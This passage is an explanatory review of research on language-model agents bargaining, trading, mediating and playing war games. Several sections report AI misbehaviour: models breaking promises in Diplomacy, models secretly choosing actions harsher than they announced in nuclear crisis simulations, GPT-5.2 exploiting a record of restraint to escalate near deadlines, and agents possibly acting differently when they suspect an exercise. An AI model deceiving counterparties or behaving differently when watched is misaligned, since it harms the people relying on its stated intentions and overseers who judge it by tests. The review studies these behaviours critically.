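The procedure for reaching agreement can matter as much as the agents. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) tested the same models in the same small market under five trading rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome was three trades with a total gain of 120.

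| Trading rule | Share of possible gain achieved | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed price and a central rule matches them | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Agents arrive one at a time and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Random pairs each make one pair of proposals | 56.4% | 1.91 |

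Random pairs did worst partly because of the pairing itself. If the buyer who values the good at 100 meets the seller whose cost is 85, they can gain only 15 between them. Even if every pair made every worthwhile trade, random pairing would achieve only about 84 per cent of the possible gain on average. The remaining 28 points of the loss came from pairs that could have traded but whose proposals didn't meet.

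The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the gain. Buyers got 83.7 per cent of it when sellers posted the prices, but 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices made its offers attractive enough to be accepted and gave most of the gain to the other side.

No model was best under every procedure. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved the full gain with central matching and 81 per cent (close to the ceiling) in random pairs, but only 35 per cent when agents arrived one at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved 81 per cent when agents arrived one at a time but 33 per cent in pairs. A developer that tested its agent under one procedure could badly misjudge how it would do under another. These are price negotiations, though, and agents that must agree on a rule of conduct can't always submit a number to a central matcher.

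*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to bargaining over rules, because its agents chose the terms themselves. It tested models from four developers, mixed in every possible combination, on four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without help, the agents' average payoff was 0.07 on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

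The researchers then let each agent propose a contract, and all the agents voted on which one to use. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the other player 2, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. With contracts, the average score rose to 0.80.

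In another version, the agents proposed and voted on a "mediator", a program that plays for anyone who delegates to it. A simple mediator would cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Delegating to it is never worse than defecting, and each player gets 2 if both delegate. The mediator version scored 0.70. A version with repeated play against the same opponent scored 0.59, and versions that changed opponents but showed each player's record scored between 0.23 and 0.32.

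In theory, repetition, mediators, contracts and sufficiently detailed records can all sustain full cooperation, so the differences in results come from how well the models used them. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each mechanism, so adopting one doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Contracts didn't benefit all models equally. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would get if everyone cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes too nice to the occasional defector. When they simulated users switching to whichever models scored best, cooperation rose to nearly 100 per cent under repetition, mediators and contracts. But the experiment's software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's plan, so these results show what agents can agree to when they don't have to enforce agreements themselves.

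### Choosing a name or choosing a winner

Groups can also settle on a rule without bargaining. Ashery and colleagues' *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025) studies how language models form conventions. In a typical naming game, two agents at a time each pick a name for the same object and score a point if the names match. Once one name becomes slightly more common, each agent does best by using it, and the group can converge on it without any agent making a concession.

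The problem changes when the parties prefer different conventions. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz's *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, two companies must choose how their negotiating agents will communicate. If both choose free-form language, the first company, which has a powerful model, gains 5 and the second, which has a cheaper one, gains 3. If both choose a structured format, the first gains 3 and the second gains 5. If they choose different formats, each loses 2.

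This has the same structure as the earlier choice between two scheduling programs worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), and a shared coin toss would again settle it fairly.

A third party could also settle the choice without spending anything, by promising each company a bonus of 8 if it picks free-form language and the other doesn't. Free-form language is then each company's best choice whatever the other does, so both pick it and no bonus is due. But a similar promise could equally have led both to the structured format, and each company would pay up to 2 to have the promise favour the format it prefers. In a naming game, nobody would pay to change the name, so fast agreement on a name is weak evidence that agents can agree on a rule that disadvantages one of them.

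### Promises and threats in war games

War games have the opposite problem, because they give agents plenty to fight over but sometimes little reason to settle. In Diplomacy, a board game about European powers, players negotiate freely and then write their moves in secret, so nothing forces them to keep a promise. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) found that the average share of promises a language model broke ranged from 35.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2 per cent for Kimi K2. Promises to support another player or join an attack were the most likely to be broken.

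These figures are rough because they come from eight games per model and rely on another language model, GPT-4o, to judge which promises the players broke. Failing to act also counted as a breach, so some "betrayals" may have been mistakes. Even so, few other experiments look at what happens after agents reach an agreement.

In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 models fought one another for control of a small map. The models could send messages, propose a ceasefire or peace, and issue ultimatums. They used these options often but almost never reached an agreement, and only one of the 54 matches ended in peace.

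The scoring can explain much of this apparent failure to bargain. A win was worth 3 points, a peaceful draw 1, and a defeat or mutual destruction nothing. If a fight was sure to produce a winner, two evenly matched players could each expect 1.5 points from fighting but only 1 from peace. Both should prefer peace only if the chance of mutual destruction was above one third. The prompt also opened with the two ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw.

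Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do, then secretly chose an action that could differ. The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did what it announced when little was at stake, but at higher levels of conflict it usually went further.

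No model chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices. Threats worked badly, with opponents backing down only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear-level action.

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that the models thought any concession would ruin their reputation. The game's design could also explain why they didn't yield. Both sides moved at the same time, so a model couldn't make a concession conditional on getting one in return. The models wouldn't yield alone, but they might still have signed a treaty in which both sides gave something up.

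GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of eight with one, often by escalating sharply near the end after many turns of restraint. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and were unprepared when it escalated. An agent's peaceful record can thus be a poor guide to what it will do when time is short, although the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

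The simulation also seems to support Fearon's argument about shifts in power, though only weakly. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found models reasoning that they should act before the balance changed. But the scenario itself told the rising power that its opportunity might not come again, so a model that repeated this provides little evidence that it would have reached the same conclusion by itself.

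Small changes in the instructions can affect models' decisions even when they don't suggest an answer. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. With 21 games, it is hard to separate a model's lasting tendencies from the effects of one set of prompts.

### Mediators that can only talk

Unlike the mediators in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, who could act for the parties, most human mediators can only talk to them. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models in that role. They drew 40 disputes from real conflicts in eight areas, including healthcare, international relations and quarrels within organisations, and kept only cases that ended in deadlock all three times without a mediator.

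A mediator could see the background and the conversation but not the parties' private priorities or fallbacks. After each dispute, another model rated how far the parties agreed on each topic. Yun and colleagues then calculated how much of the remaining disagreement the mediator had removed:

(agreement with the mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

For example, if the parties reach 0.4 of full agreement alone and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the gap. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4 per cent of the gap on average, and the average across all eight models was 25.9 per cent. Other studies have reported that 80 to 90 per cent of disputes are resolved, but they used a single type of dispute and didn't vary the parties' attitudes in this way.

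The mediators did best in disputes about transactions, where they closed 41.3 per cent of the gap, and worst in disputes within organisations, where they closed 16.6 per cent. This fits the idea that conduct is harder to bargain over than prices, though the two kinds of dispute differ in many other ways. The mediators also did much worse when the parties became competitive, and every mediator did worse when both parties were emotionally reactive.

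Two of the models that responded fastest to a setback, Solar Pro 3 and Qwen3-30B, were among the least successful overall, because they interrupted often without moving the parties closer together. The best time to step in depended on the dispute. Early remarks worked better when the parties were hostile or emotional, while late summaries helped more when there were three parties or a long history to track.

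DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the disputants and rated their agreement. Its ratings over the course of a dispute had a correlation of 0.82 with those of human experts. But two parties built on the same model may respond to a mediator in similar ways, and nobody tested whether they would have kept the agreements they reached.

### What the agents knew and what they had to lose

Many of the games that researchers use to test language models are described in the models' training data. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audited 576 simulations of social behaviour and asked six recent models to guess each study's purpose from its instructions. The guesses were correct in 65.2 per cent of cases. The purpose of classic games was especially easy to guess. In every study about dividing a sum that the auditors could check, at least half the models identified what was being tested. The auditors also found that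 50.6 per cent of the prompts constrained the agents in ways that determined the result in advance.

They repeated five experiments under stricter conditions, and the reported effects often disappeared or reversed. Their criticism is mainly about studies that use language models as stand-ins for people. It applies less to studies of how AI agents themselves behave, since an agent that negotiates for a company will also know that it is negotiating. Even so, an agent may act differently when it thinks the whole situation is an exercise.

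Whether agents cooperate smoothly or refuse to make concessions can depend on the setting, and neither behaviour is likely to be a fixed trait of the models. *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks* (2026) found that simulated teams shared information and built consensus easily but showed little disagreement or pressure to negotiate. The war games showed the reverse, with agents refusing to make concessions.

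The agents also had nothing of their own to lose. They earned points because a prompt told them to, and an agent that starved in the fishing game was removed. Points are a reasonable substitute for real stakes if real agents will also pursue whatever goal their instructions give them. They are less convincing for predicting what an agent will risk in a real conflict, especially since Zhou and Ackerman found that models barely worked harder for outcomes they ranked highly.

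A small change to the fishing game would make it a much better test of bargaining over rules. Suppose five of the ten agents need 1 fish each per round, the other five need 1.4, and the lake can sustain a total catch of 15. If every agent may take 1.5, those in the first group have 0.5 each to spare and those in the second have only 0.1. If the limit is 1.3 for the first group and 1.7 for the second, every agent has 0.3 to spare. Both rules keep all ten agents alive, but each group prefers a different one and can defend it as fair. Researchers could give the two groups models from different developers, let them negotiate, and then check over 50 rounds whether the group that didn't get its preferred rule still follows the agreed one.
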